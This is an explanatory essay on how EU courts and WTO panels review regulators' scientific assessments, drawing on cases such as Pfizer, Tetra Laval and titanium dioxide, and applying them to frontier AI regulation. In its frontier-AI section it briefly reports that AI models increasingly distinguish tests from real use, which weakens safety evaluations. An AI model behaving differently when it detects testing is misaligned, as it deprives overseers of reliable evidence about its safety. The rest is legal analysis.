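# How EU courts and WTO panels review regulators' scientific judgments, and what this means for frontier AI

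## What does it mean for judges to defer to a regulator's science?

Governments restrict products they believe are dangerous, and scientists often disagree about the danger. When a company or a foreign government challenges a restriction, judges with no scientific training have to decide how far to second-guess the officials who weighed the evidence. Lawyers use the term "standard of review" for how closely a court or panel examines a decision that someone else had the power to make. A judge who defers accepts the regulator's judgment within limits, even where the judge might have decided otherwise.

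Courts of the European Union and panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have reviewed regulators' scientific judgments for decades. EU courts ask whether the regulator made a "manifest error of assessment", while WTO panels make an "objective assessment" of the matter. A few governments have begun to put legal duties on developers of the most capable AI models, where the evidence of danger is thinner than for most foods or chemicals and changes faster. Neither EU courts nor WTO panels are known to have ruled on evidence of that kind, so any account of how they would treat it has to extend existing law to new facts.

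### Three judges and a food dye

Suppose a regulator bans a food dye. Of five studies on rats, two found liver tumours and three found nothing. Whether the ban survives in court depends on what the law requires, who has to prove it, and how closely the judge reviews the decision. Commentary on such cases often fails to separate these three questions.

The wording of the statute determines what a regulator must show. A judge would probably find two positive rat studies out of five insufficient if the statute allows a ban only on substances that cause cancer in humans, but sufficient if it allows a ban wherever there are reasonable grounds for concern.

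The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. According to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website, European consumers must in most cases show that a product is dangerous, but for medicines, pesticides and food additives, the manufacturer must show that the product is safe before selling it. If the regulator's decision is later challenged in court, the challenger normally has to show that the regulator made an error. The maker of the dye could therefore bear the burden twice, first before the regulator and then before the judge.

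The standard of review, in the strict sense, is how closely a judge examines the regulator's decision. In de novo review, at one end of the scale, the judge decides afresh whether the dye is harmful, after reading the five studies and hearing toxicologists. If she finds the three negative studies more convincing, she strikes down the ban, however careful the regulator was. Under total deference, at the other end, she checks only whether an official signed the ban, so the studies make no difference.

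A judge who takes the middle position asks whether a careful expert could reach the regulator's conclusion. He checks that the regulator read all five studies, reported them accurately and gave an intelligible reason for giving more weight to the two positive ones, but he does not choose between the positive and negative studies himself. He will uphold a ban that passes this review even if he would never have imposed it. If the regulator never read the three negative studies, he will strike down the ban, even though it may well be right on the science.

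EU courts and WTO panels both work somewhere between deciding the scientific question afresh (de novo review) and simply accepting the regulator's answer. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), a case about a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, the WTO's appeal tribunal, the Appellate Body, rejected both de novo review "as such" and "total deference" (quoted in Guzman 2009, *Determining the Appropriate Standard of Review in WTO Disputes*). Guzman writes that the ruling excludes only the extremes, and that almost every standard anyone would seriously propose lies between them.

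The WTO agreement on anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on goods that exporters sell abroad too cheaply) is more exact, and requires panels to ask something close to the middle judge's question. A panel must let a national authority's evaluation stand if the authority established the facts properly and evaluated them without bias, even if the panel might have reached a different conclusion. The SPS Agreement, the WTO agreement on measures against food-borne risks, pests and diseases, has no such clause, and the big scientific disputes have arisen under it.

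A judge can also defer more on some questions than on others in the same case. Guzman points out that WTO panels decide pure questions of WTO law afresh, since otherwise each state could interpret its obligations to suit itself, but that questions of fact leave more room for deference. It is therefore usually more useful to ask how much a court defers on a particular part of a decision than how deferential it is overall.

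### Luxembourg and Geneva

Article 263 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) lets the EU courts in Luxembourg review laws and other binding acts of the EU institutions and agencies, but not recommendations or opinions. Member states, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission may all sue. A company may challenge an act addressed to it. To challenge any other act, it must normally show that the act concerns it directly and individually. Direct concern alone is enough for a "regulatory act" that needs no implementing measures, a category that *Plaumann Withering* (Winter, 2023) describes as general executive acts. Private challengers begin in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and appeals on points of law go to the Court of Justice. Challengers have two months to sue.

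If a challenger wins, the court annuls the act, declaring it void under *Article 264* of the same treaty. It may preserve some of the act's effects if it thinks this necessary, but it does not write a replacement. The regulator can reconsider the matter and, with better data or better reasons, may impose the same restriction again.

Only governments can bring a case at the WTO, so a company must persuade its own government to take up its complaint. The case must concern a measure by which one WTO member affects another's trade. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the governments first consult each other, normally for up to 60 days, and the complainant can then demand a panel, usually of three people. The qualifications that the Understanding lists for panelists are all in trade law, trade policy and earlier disputes. None are in science,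 but panels may consult outside experts.

A complainant that wins before a WTO panel gets a much weaker remedy than annulment. The panel recommends that the losing government bring its measure into conformity with the agreement, and the measure stays in force in the meantime. The government has a "reasonable period" to comply, which as a guideline should not exceed 15 months. If it does nothing, the complainant may ask for permission to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the other side's goods, up to the value of the trade it has lost. A government can therefore keep its restriction if it is willing to accept the tariffs.

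Under WTO rules, a panel report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore currently keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

An American company could challenge an EU restriction in Luxembourg while the United States government challenges the same restriction in Geneva. Neither system's founding text specifies how closely judges should review a regulator's science, so the judges had to work out most of the answer themselves. Article 263 lists grounds for review, such as lack of competence and infringement of the treaties, but doesn't set out how closely to examine a scientific finding. Article 11 of the WTO text requires an "objective assessment", which Guzman observes does not settle how much panels should defer.

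### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

Risk assessment is the scientific evaluation of how likely and how serious a harm is. For the dye, toxicologists would ask what dose produces tumours in rats, what the equivalent dose is for a person, and how much of the dye people eat. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) calls for an evaluation that is as complete as possible and identifies the degree of uncertainty at each stage. It also notes that in *EC–Hormones* the Appellate Body rejected the panel's view that a risk assessment must be quantitative and must establish a minimum degree of risk.

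Risk management is the political decision about what level of risk to accept and what to do about it. Suppose the toxicologists agree that the dye will cause one extra cancer in every million people who eat it. One government might ban it, another might require a label, and a third might do nothing, and all three could have read the science correctly. The European Commission calls choosing an acceptable level of risk an "eminently political" responsibility, and says that the EU, like every WTO member, has the right to set its own level of protection. In practice, the science is harder to separate from the policy. A toxicologist who divides the safe dose for rats by 100 rather than by 10 to get a safe dose for people is choosing how cautious to be, and a court has to decide whether to treat that choice as science or as policy.

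The precautionary principle lets a government act before science has established the full extent of a risk. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. According to the European Commission, a regulator must first identify a potentially dangerous effect, evaluate the available science, and find that it leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. Any measure it then takes must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, consistent with its treatment of similar risks, and open to review as knowledge improves. Under a related rule in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, a government may act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, but must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

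People disagree about how much the precautionary principle demands. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), most experts think that it does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof, and there is no agreed method for deciding when to apply it. The European Commission has called it a full-fledged principle of international law, which is further than many lawyers would go. The Commission was not a neutral observer, having lost *EC–Hormones* two years earlier. In the food dye example, precaution mainly changes what the law requires, and it can sometimes move the burden of proof onto the producer. It does not determine how closely the judge reviews the regulator's science, although a regulator that has to establish less has fewer chances to make a mistake.

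### Why evidence about frontier AI is contested

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering questions in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of their dangers, written with guidance from over 100 experts and based on evidence published before December 2025. It covers only the science and makes no specific policy recommendations, which roughly follows the division between assessing risk and managing it.

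The experts find it plausible that AI progress will slow or plateau by 2030, for instance because data or energy runs short. They find it equally plausible that progress will continue at its current rate, or that it will accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself. A regulator's estimate of how likely a serious harm is by the end of the decade depends on which of these happens, and the experts do not say which one to plan for.

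Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that an AI model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes a reassuring result weaker evidence of safety. Toxicology studies on rats do not have this problem. The evidence is robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for dangers that may come with future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

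The same authors call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A court that insisted on conclusive data would in effect force governments to wait.

### The case for deference, and the case against

The obvious argument for deference is expertise. A regulator has specialist staff, time to gather data and experience of the field, whereas a judge has one case file and a deadline. Judges can call expert witnesses, but a judge who cannot follow the science may believe the wrong expert. Guzman makes the same comparison between national governments and WTO panels, which implies that deference should shrink where the regulator's advantage shrinks. He gives the example of deciding whether two products are "like" each other. The government knows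 more than the panel if the answer depends on local tastes and habits, but the panel can do the calculation itself if the answer depends on standard economics and public data. For frontier AI, the regulator's advantage over a judge is real but may be narrower than it is for chemicals, because developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

The argument from democracy concerns how much risk to accept. It holds that regulators should make this choice because they answer to an elected government or parliament and judges do not, which would be true even if the judges were better scientists. Guzman notes that a poor country may reasonably accept a larger health risk than a rich one in return for cheaper food, and he finds it hard to see why an international tribunal should overrule either country's choice if trade had nothing to do with it.

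The case against deference starts with the risk that a government's stated health reason is not its real one. Guzman asks what would follow if Europe had really banned hormone-treated beef to help its own farmers. The government would be tempted to find a health reason, and a tribunal that accepted any health reason would be useless as a check on protectionism. Democratic accountability makes this worse, since politicians answer to their own farmers and not to foreign ones. A tribunal can be neutral between the two. But an honest health ban and a disguised trade barrier can look identical on paper, and the judge has to decide how closely to look before knowing which it is.

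A regulator can act arbitrarily even when nobody is protecting an industry. Officials can misread a study, leave out inconvenient ones, or decide first and collect the evidence afterwards. Expertise is a reason to trust a regulator only if the regulator used it, and a judge cannot know that without looking at the work. So even people who favour strong deference on the science usually want the judge to check the reasoning. Suspicion of protectionism would also be hard to avoid with frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and an EU restriction would fall mainly on foreign companies, whatever its motive.

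## What do EU courts check when they look for a manifest error?

EU judges look for a manifest error by working through a list of checks, some of them quite searching, although the term suggests a blunder that anyone would notice. Much of the list comes from cases about a subsidy for a textile factory, customs duty on a microscope, and a merger of two packaging companies, none of which involved danger. The leading case on uncertain science is *Pfizer*, about antibiotics in animal feed, in which the judges upheld a ban that the EU's own scientific committee had not supported.

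### How wrong does the regulator have to be?

In 1994 the European Commission allowed the British government to give £61 million to Hualon, a subsidiary of a Taiwanese group, for a textile plant in Belfast. Two trade associations sued. The Commission had expected the plant to create 1,800 direct jobs, but the associations expected between 950 and 1,050, based on modern textile factories elsewhere in Western Europe.

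In paragraph 56 of *AIUFFASS and AKT v Commission* (1996), the Court of First Instance (renamed the General Court in 2009) said it would check whether the Commission had followed the procedural rules, given reasons and stated the facts accurately, and whether it had made a manifest error in assessing those facts or misused its powers. The court would not substitute its own economic assessment for the Commission's. Under paragraph 59, to show a manifest error, challengers must produce enough evidence to make the Commission's factual assessments "implausible".

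Showing that the regulator is probably wrong is therefore not enough. A judge who thinks 1,000 jobs more likely than 1,800 must still uphold the decision if 1,800 is a credible figure. The associations lost on this point because the court found that their evidence on labour costs and output per worker did not relate directly to the number of jobs. That seems harsh, since dividing a factory's planned output by typical output per worker is an ordinary way to estimate its workforce. But the British government had answered that the Community had no integrated plant of that size for comparison, and that it would pay each stage of the subsidy only as the jobs appeared.

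The judges also checked, under paragraph 57, whether the Commission had followed its own published guidelines on aid to the textile industry. So if a regulator publishes its method for assessing a risk, challengers can also argue that it didn't follow that method.

### What a regulator owes in return for its discretion

If the judges had checked only whether a decision was plausible, a regulator could have protected almost any decision by calling it technical. The Court of Justice had already limited this risk in *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991).

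The Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope. Scientific instruments entered the European Community free of duty unless a European manufacturer made one of equivalent scientific value. German customs demanded DM 31,110 in duty, and in 1983 the Commission decided that a Philips model was equivalent. Germany's Federal Finance Court, which heard the university's case, doubted whether judges could keep checking such decisions only for manifest errors and misuse of power.

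The Court of Justice accepted in paragraph 13 that the Commission needs a "power of appraisal" when it makes complex technical evaluations. In paragraph 14, it added that when an institution has such a power, the rights of the people it deals with become even more important. The institution must examine "carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case", which lawyers call the duty of care. It must also hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The court explained that without these guarantees, judges could not verify whether the decision had the factual and legal basis it depended on.

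The Commission had failed on every count. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts, because it had no other information about the instruments. Yet nothing showed that the experts knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, or that they had asked anyone who did. The university knew best what it needed the instrument for, but it had no chance to address the experts or comment on their material. For its reasons, the Commission had copied the wording of an earlier decision.

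The court declared the decision invalid without comparing the two microscopes, so the Philips model may have been just as good. The first failing is especially relevant to a regulator with no scientists of its own. If it follows its advisers automatically, any gap in their expertise becomes a legal defect in its decision.

EU judges still enforce such procedural duties strictly. *Food Hygiene for Fish*, by the law firm Altius, describes a recent example. The General Court ruled that the Commission cannot avoid a mandatory consultation by calling new obligations for food businesses "clarifications", and that it must have a scientific basis for such rules.

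### Testing the evidence itself

The most detailed statement of the test comes from merger law. Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger because it predicted that Tetra would use its dominance in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines, through tied sales, price wars and loyalty rebates, and would dominate the market for those machines by 2005. The Court of First Instance found the evidence for this unconvincing and annulled the decision. The Commission appealed, arguing that the lower court had left it too little discretion.

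The Commission lost again in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). In paragraph 39, the Court of Justice held that the Commission's margin of discretion does not stop judges from reviewing how it interprets economic information. Judges must establish whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it is "capable of substantiating" the Commission's conclusions.

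In the food dye example from the previous section, a regulator would fail on accuracy if it miscounted the tumours, and on reliability if it used a study in which the laboratory mixed up the rats. It would fail on consistency if its sources contradicted each other and it had no explanation, and on completeness if it left out the three negative studies. The last check, whether the evidence can support the conclusion, is the hardest to apply. Suppose both positive studies gave the rats doses thousands of times higher than any person eats. Even if the regulator reported those studies accurately, it may have no evidence that the dye endangers people at normal doses.

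Tetra Laval also matters because the Commission was making a prediction. The court observed in paragraphs 42 to 44 that evidence about past events is often plentiful, whereas forecasting requires comparing several possible chains of cause and effect. In a merger of this kind, those chains were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish", so the quality of the Commission's evidence was "particularly important". Claims about what future AI models might do are also predictions, and a company challenging a restriction on such models would surely quote this passage.

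It is not obvious how to reconcile this with *AIUFFASS*, which protects any assessment that is not implausible, while the merger judgment requires better evidence when the future is harder to predict. The statutes partly explain the difference. Merger law obliged the Commission to approve the deal unless it could establish that competition would be significantly impeded. A statute that allows precautionary action lets the regulator claim less, perhaps only that a serious harm is possible and that the data give some grounds for fearing it, so the evidence has less to support.

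The Court of Justice has also used the formula outside merger cases. In 2008 it applied the formula to air-quality data in a dispute between the Netherlands and the Commission over soot from diesel vehicles. In 2011 it repeated the formula in a cartel case, *KME Germany* (paragraph 94).

### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

For decades, European farmers fed their animals small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Regular use of any antibiotic favours the bacteria that resist it. Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramin family of antibiotics, which doctors hoped to use on patients whose infections no longer responded to other drugs. If resistant bacteria, or the genes that made them resistant, passed from farm animals to people, streptogramins might stop working in patients before doctors had made much use of them.

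Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998, and the Commission then asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for advice. According to *Precautionary principle*, a German Law Journal article on the case, the committee replied on 10 July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify the ban. It sympathised with Denmark's concern, but said that nobody could yet carry out a full risk assessment.

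In December 1998, on the Commission's proposal, the Council nevertheless withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics across the EU. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. In June 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending. The court announced this ruling under the title *Economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health* (1999).

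The institutions gave several reasons for departing from the committee's conclusion. International and national health bodies had recommended that farmers stop using antibiotics as growth promoters where doctors needed the same or related drugs. Denmark had also reported a new experiment on live rats, which the institutions read as further evidence that resistance could pass between bacteria in the gut. Much of the disagreement, though, was about what to do under uncertainty. The committee saw no immediate danger and wanted better data, but the institutions thought that by the time anyone had proof of harm to patients, it might be too late to reverse the spread of resistance.

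The ruling came in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (September 2002). On the same day, the court stated nearly identical rules in *Alpharma v Council* (2002), which concerned bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics.

The court held in paragraph 142 of *Pfizer* that a regulator acting on the precautionary principle does not need conclusive scientific evidence that a risk is real or of how serious it would be. But under paragraphs 143 and 144, the regulator may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, based on "mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified. The data available at the time must adequately back up the risk, even if they do not prove it. The regulator also may not insist on zero risk, since no scientist can prove that an antibiotic in feed will never cause harm.

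Where the evidence of a risk went beyond conjecture but fell short of proof, the court let the institutions decide how much risk was unacceptable. They could consider how severe and widespread the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might be delayed. A small chance of permanently losing an important medicine could therefore justify a ban even if an equal chance of a brief illness would not.

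Before using this freedom, the regulator must have experts carry out a risk assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow. Under paragraph 159 of *Pfizer*, their advice must meet the principles of excellence, independence and transparency. If the data are too poor for a full assessment, the regulator may still act, at very short notice if necessary. But it must have enough reliable information to understand the scientific question and to judge whether the risk exceeds the level it has set as acceptable for society. The court treated the assessment as a procedural guarantee against arbitrary measures, like the duty of care in the microscope case.

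A regulator does not have to follow its experts. The court reasoned that scientists have scientific legitimacy but neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility (paragraph 201). However, a regulator that rejects their opinion must give specific reasons, and those reasons must be of a scientific level "at least commensurate" with the opinion (paragraph 199). Public anxiety is not enough, so officials need scientific material of comparable weight, whether from other experts, published studies or the committee's own analysis.

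In *Alpharma*, the institutions had banned bacitracin zinc without getting the committee's opinion on it. The court upheld that ban too, but held that institutions may act without such an opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity (paragraph 213).

The court upheld the virginiamycin ban because it found that the institutions had met these conditions. They had used parts of the committee's analysis, explained why they did not share its conclusion, and cited other scientific work that supported their position. The court held that they could reasonably conclude from this material that virginiamycin in feed posed a risk to human health. It also rejected Pfizer's other complaints, such as inadequate reasons and breach of its legitimate expectations, according to an abstract of the case by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

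### Does the court review the reasoning or the science?

In *Pfizer*, the court arguably reviewed whether the institutions' reasoning was valid, without deciding whether the science was true. Paragraph 393 supports this reading, because the judges said there that it was not for them to assess the merits of the competing scientific views and substitute their own assessment for the institutions'. They never decided whether virginiamycin in pig feed would in fact make human medicines useless.

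Under paragraph 248 of *Alpharma*, a challenger can attack an assessment only on the facts and law that the institutions had, or should have had, when they acted. If a study in 2001 had conclusively shown that virginiamycin was safe, it would have given the Council a good reason to lift the ban, but it would not have made the 1998 decision unlawful. A regulator also cannot use later evidence to defend a ban that was badly supported when it was adopted.

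Still, the description understates what the judges do, because EU courts check a regulator's premises as well as its logic. A judge has to form some view of the science to decide whether a rat experiment is reliable, or whether it can support a conclusion about people. In its 2022 ruling on titanium dioxide, the General Court even questioned the particle density that experts had used in a calculation. The requirement to be "adequately backed up by the scientific data" is itself a minimum standard of evidence, and a regulator with sound logic but no data would fail it.

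The court asks whether the available science could support the decision, not whether the decision is scientifically correct. The judgments express this standard in words such as "adequately" and "capable" and never quantify it, so two careful judges could read the virginiamycin file and disagree about whether it met the standard. In *Pfizer*, the court upheld the ban although the EU's own specialist committee thought the data did not justify one. This suggests that the court requires fairly little evidence when the possible harm is grave and possibly irreversible.

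### Legislators, regulators and proportionality

Judges also consider who made the choice. When the European Parliament and the Council legislate, they weigh science together with costs, politics and competing interests, and the courts are reluctant to redo that work. Since *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to the EU's ban on hormones in livestock, courts reviewing agricultural policy have usually asked whether the measure is "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective.

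The Court of Justice extended this latitude to predictions in *Jippes* (2001), a case about the EU's ban on preventive vaccination against foot-and-mouth disease. According to the summary on animallaw.info, the court held that when a legislature cannot accurately predict the effects of its rules, judges may fault its assessment only if it appears "manifestly incorrect" given the information available at the time. The merger judgment four years later seems much stricter, but in that case the Commission was applying a statute to one deal and had to meet the conditions the legislature had set.

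Those statutory conditions are the main difference between the two kinds of review. A legislature can decide what grounds justify a ban, while a regulator acting under existing law must show that the grounds in the statute are present. The feed-additives directive, for example, required "serious reasons" concerning health before the institutions could reserve an antibiotic for medical use. Procedural rights also differ. The Munich university had a right to be heard because the Commission was deciding its individual case. Alpharma had no such right before the Council adopted a general measure, even though the measure concerned it directly and individually.

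Legislators must still be able to show how they reached their decision. *Afton Chemical* (2010) concerned MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese. In 2009 the Parliament and the Council capped the manganese from MMT in fuel at 6 milligrams per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014, and required a label at the pump. Afton, which made MMT, argued that the legislature had made manifest errors of assessment. The Commission's impact assessment had not proposed any such limits, but the Court of Justice held that an impact assessment does not bind the Parliament or the Council. In paragraph 34, however, it required the institutions to show that they had actually exercised their discretion, which meant considering all the relevant factors and circumstances. The court was satisfied that they had, and upheld both the limits and the label. It took a similar approach in *Blaise* (2019), where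 it upheld the EU's pesticide regulation in a case that began when activists damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller.

A restriction that passes these checks must also be proportionate. Under the standard test, set out in paragraph 324 of *Alpharma*, the measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, the institution must choose the least onerous of the appropriate measures, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. If a warning label protected people from the food dye as well as a ban would, the regulator should choose the label.

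In practice, paragraph 325 weakens this considerably, because where the institutions have broad discretion, the court will annul a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. The dye's maker might persuade a judge that a label would probably work and still lose, because a ban is an obvious way to stop people eating the dye and the regulator could reasonably doubt that people read labels.

The courts can be equally lenient when the Commission acts under a statute. In *Gowan* (2010), the Commission had approved the fungicide fenarimol for only 18 months and only on certain crops, because of concern that it might interfere with hormones. The manufacturer objected that the scientific evaluation had found the risks of wider use acceptable. The Court of Justice held that the precautionary principle justifies restrictions when studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise but real harm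 to health remains likely should the risk materialise, as long as the restrictions are objective and non-discriminatory. It found no manifest error and did not consider the restrictions disproportionate. The General Court followed this case law in 2018 when it upheld restrictions on neonicotinoid insecticides.

Fenarimol and MMT stayed on sale for some uses, and the legislature told the Commission to develop a method for testing the risks of metallic fuel additives such as MMT. Regulators can defend partial measures more easily because the company keeps part of its market and the authorities commit to a review. But courts can also uphold a complete ban. Pfizer lost the whole European feed market for virginiamycin, and the court still found the ban proportionate. The regulation required the Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000.

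## When have EU courts struck down or upheld a scientific assessment?

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics, paper, cosmetics, medicines and toys. In 2019 the European Commission decided to classify some of its powders as a suspected cause of cancer. The companies that challenged the decision won in both EU courts, although the Court of Justice held that the General Court had gone too far in annulling it. The case is a good guide to what EU judges are allowed to say about a regulator's science, partly because non-scientists can follow the dispute.

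### How full were the rats' lungs?

In May 2016 ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational safety, proposed classifying titanium dioxide as a substance presumed to cause cancer in people who inhale it. The European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment agreed by consensus in September 2017 on a weaker category, "suspected" carcinogen. The Commission adopted that category for powder containing at least 1% of particles with a diameter of 10 micrometres or less. The General Court set out this history in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), its judgment on actions brought by manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment.

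The classification required a warning label but did not ban anything. It could still have led to later bans or restrictions, according to Fieldfisher's *Titanium Dioxide* (2025), a law firm's commentary that welcomes the outcome as a win for industry.

The committee relied most heavily on one experiment, known as the Heinrich study, in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling titanium dioxide. The companies called the study unreliable. DLA Piper's *EU court annuls regulation on titanium dioxide* explains that ANSES itself had doubted the study because of the researchers' choice of rats and their use of only a single, excessive dose.

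The companies' main objection concerned "lung overload". Cells called macrophages normally clear dust from the lungs, but if a rat inhales too much, they cannot keep up, the lungs become chronically inflamed, and tumours can follow. Other dusts that dissolve poorly can do the same, even if they are not very toxic in themselves. So if the rats' lungs were grossly overfilled, their tumours would be weak evidence about titanium dioxide in particular. The committee accepted that overload contributed to the tumours, but it had to check that the overload in this experiment was not so extreme that the results were worthless.

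For this it used a formula called the Morrow calculation, which depends on the volume of dust in the lungs. That volume is the dust's mass divided by its density. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat's lungs hold 40 milligrams of dust. At a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre, the dust fills 10 cubic millimetres. At half that density, it fills 20 cubic millimetres. A committee that uses too high a density will therefore underestimate how full the lungs were.

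The committee used the density of single particles. But the particles in the Heinrich study were nano-sized and tended to clump, and clumps are less dense than single particles because of the gaps inside them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the General Court held that the committee had failed to account for the clumps' lower density and the extra room they took up, which made its finding that the overload was acceptable "implausible". Because the Commission had based its regulation on the committee's opinion, it had made the same manifest error.

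The General Court also held that titanium dioxide lacked the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer that EU law requires for this kind of classification. The court took the phrase to mean a property that a substance has in and of itself, whereas titanium dioxide was dangerous only as breathable particles, and only in quantities that overloaded the lungs. The committee itself had called the hazard "non-intrinsic in a classical sense", and the Commission had noted in the classification that the hazard arises when someone inhales enough dust to impair the lungs' ability to clear it.

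### A wrong reason for the right result

France and the Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice ruled on 1 August 2025. They argued first that the General Court should not have treated one study as "decisive", since EU chemicals law requires regulators to weigh all the evidence together. The Court of Justice rejected this argument because weighing evidence can mean giving one study more weight than the others, and the committee's wording showed how much depended on the overload calculation. Challengers can therefore overturn a classification by finding a serious flaw in a single study, if the regulator relied on it heavily enough. A regulator would be safer if it could show that its conclusion holds without that study.

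The appeal partly succeeded on the density of the particles. The Court of Justice agreed that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review by deciding whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because that question required a scientific assessment (press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025).

But judges could still check whether the committee had considered clumping when it chose the value. In paragraph 107, which Fieldfisher quotes, the Court of Justice repeated the rule from *Afton Chemical* that authorities must be able to show that they "actually exercised their discretion". It found in paragraph 121 that the General Court could not have concluded from the committee's opinion that the committee had taken clumping into account when it decided to use the standard density. The court added in paragraph 123 that scientific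 uncertainty about clumping did not excuse the committee from considering it. It therefore substituted this reasoning for the General Court's and left the annulment in place.

If the General Court's reasoning had stood, the committee could hardly have used the same density again. The Court of Justice's reasoning leaves it free to consider clumping, explain why the standard density is still good enough, and reach the same conclusion about the Heinrich study. The committee would still have to deal with the "intrinsic property" problem, which the Court of Justice did not rule on because the General Court had included it only for completeness. If a new classification relied on the same mechanism, the General Court would probably object again, and nobody yet knows whether the Court of Justice would agree.

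In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the campaign group foodwatch called the judgment contradictory and feared it would encourage industry to challenge more classifications. The judgment is not really contradictory, since an appeal court can think that a lower court reached the right result for a bad reason. The fear about future challenges is more reasonable, because the classification was overturned over something the committee's experts had not explained, even though they had reached a consensus.

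### Advocate General Ćapeta's disagreement

Before the Court of Justice rules, one of its advocates general may give an independent opinion, which does not bind the judges. In February 2025, Advocate General Ćapeta recommended setting aside the General Court's judgment. "The courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists", she wrote in paragraph 86 of her opinion. In her view, EU chemicals law makes the Commission the final interpreter of the data when the science on a hazardous substance is uncertain. She thought the General Court should have asked only whether the committee had objectively examined the factors it needed to choose a density.

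Ćapeta thought that the committee had done so. She pointed out that even the General Court acknowledged that the committee had considered clumping and its effect on density. If so, the General Court had annulled the classification because it disagreed with the committee's answer. She sympathised with the complaint that the committee had not clearly explained its choice, but wrote in paragraph 100 that "an insufficient explanation" does not prove that the committee overlooked a relevant fact.

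Ćapeta and the Court of Justice agreed that judges may not choose the particle density themselves, and that the General Court had done so. The committee knew that the particles clump, but it used the density of unclumped particles and did not clearly say why. Ćapeta was willing to infer that it had considered using the density of clumped particles and decided against it. The Court of Justice would not make that inference, because it expects the regulator to show its reasoning.

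The court's answer fits better with the microscope case, in which the duty of care existed partly so that judges could verify how the Commission had reached its decision. Under Ćapeta's approach, a regulator could fare better in court by explaining less. But the court's approach also has a drawback, because an expert committee makes many small technical choices in one opinion, and a company with good lawyers and toxicologists can search them all for one that the committee did not explain.

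Ćapeta would still have let judges annul a classification if the regulator's choice was "scientifically impossible". Fieldfisher objects that this threshold would make judicial review largely ineffective. The firm advises companies, so it has an interest in stricter review, but its objection has some merit. In *AIUFFASS*, the textile subsidy case, challengers had to show only that the assessment was implausible. A standard density for clumped particles, for example, might be a poor approximation without being impossible. The Court of Justice did not comment on her proposed threshold.

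She also disagreed with the General Court about intrinsic properties, among which she would have included hazards that come from a substance's form, physical state or use, because the law is meant to protect health. Since the General Court had not dealt with all of the companies' arguments, she proposed sending the case back to it.

### Can judges spot an omission without doing any science?

In *Titanium dioxide*, the law firm Altius describes the General Court's role as a "negative" review, in which the court may identify manifest errors but may not determine the correct technical outcome. Altius concedes that the distinction is subtle, because finding an error often requires the court to examine the same considerations that determine the right answer.

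The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux goes further and argues that the distinction often fails in practice. He sorts the flaws that EU courts may correct into five types:

- misuse of powers
- procedural errors
- failure to give adequate reasons
- methodological errors in processing the facts and data, such as leaving out a relevant factor
- manifestly wrong assessments, where the evidence is inaccurate, unreliable or incapable of supporting the conclusion

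Lawyers rarely argue about whether courts may correct the first three. The titanium dioxide case depended on the difference between a methodological error and a manifestly wrong assessment. The Court of Justice presented the committee's failure as purely methodological, but Bailleux thinks the Court was also reviewing the assessment itself and did not want to admit it. Judges must decide that clumping matters before they can fault a committee for ignoring it, and that decision is a scientific judgment.

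He also thinks that the Court of Justice misread the General Court, which he says held only that the committee could not presume the standard density to be right. The General Court's press release gives some support to both readings. In it, the court lists factors that the committee left out, which sounds like a methodological error, but it also states that the standard density is always higher than the density of clumps and finds the committee's result implausible.

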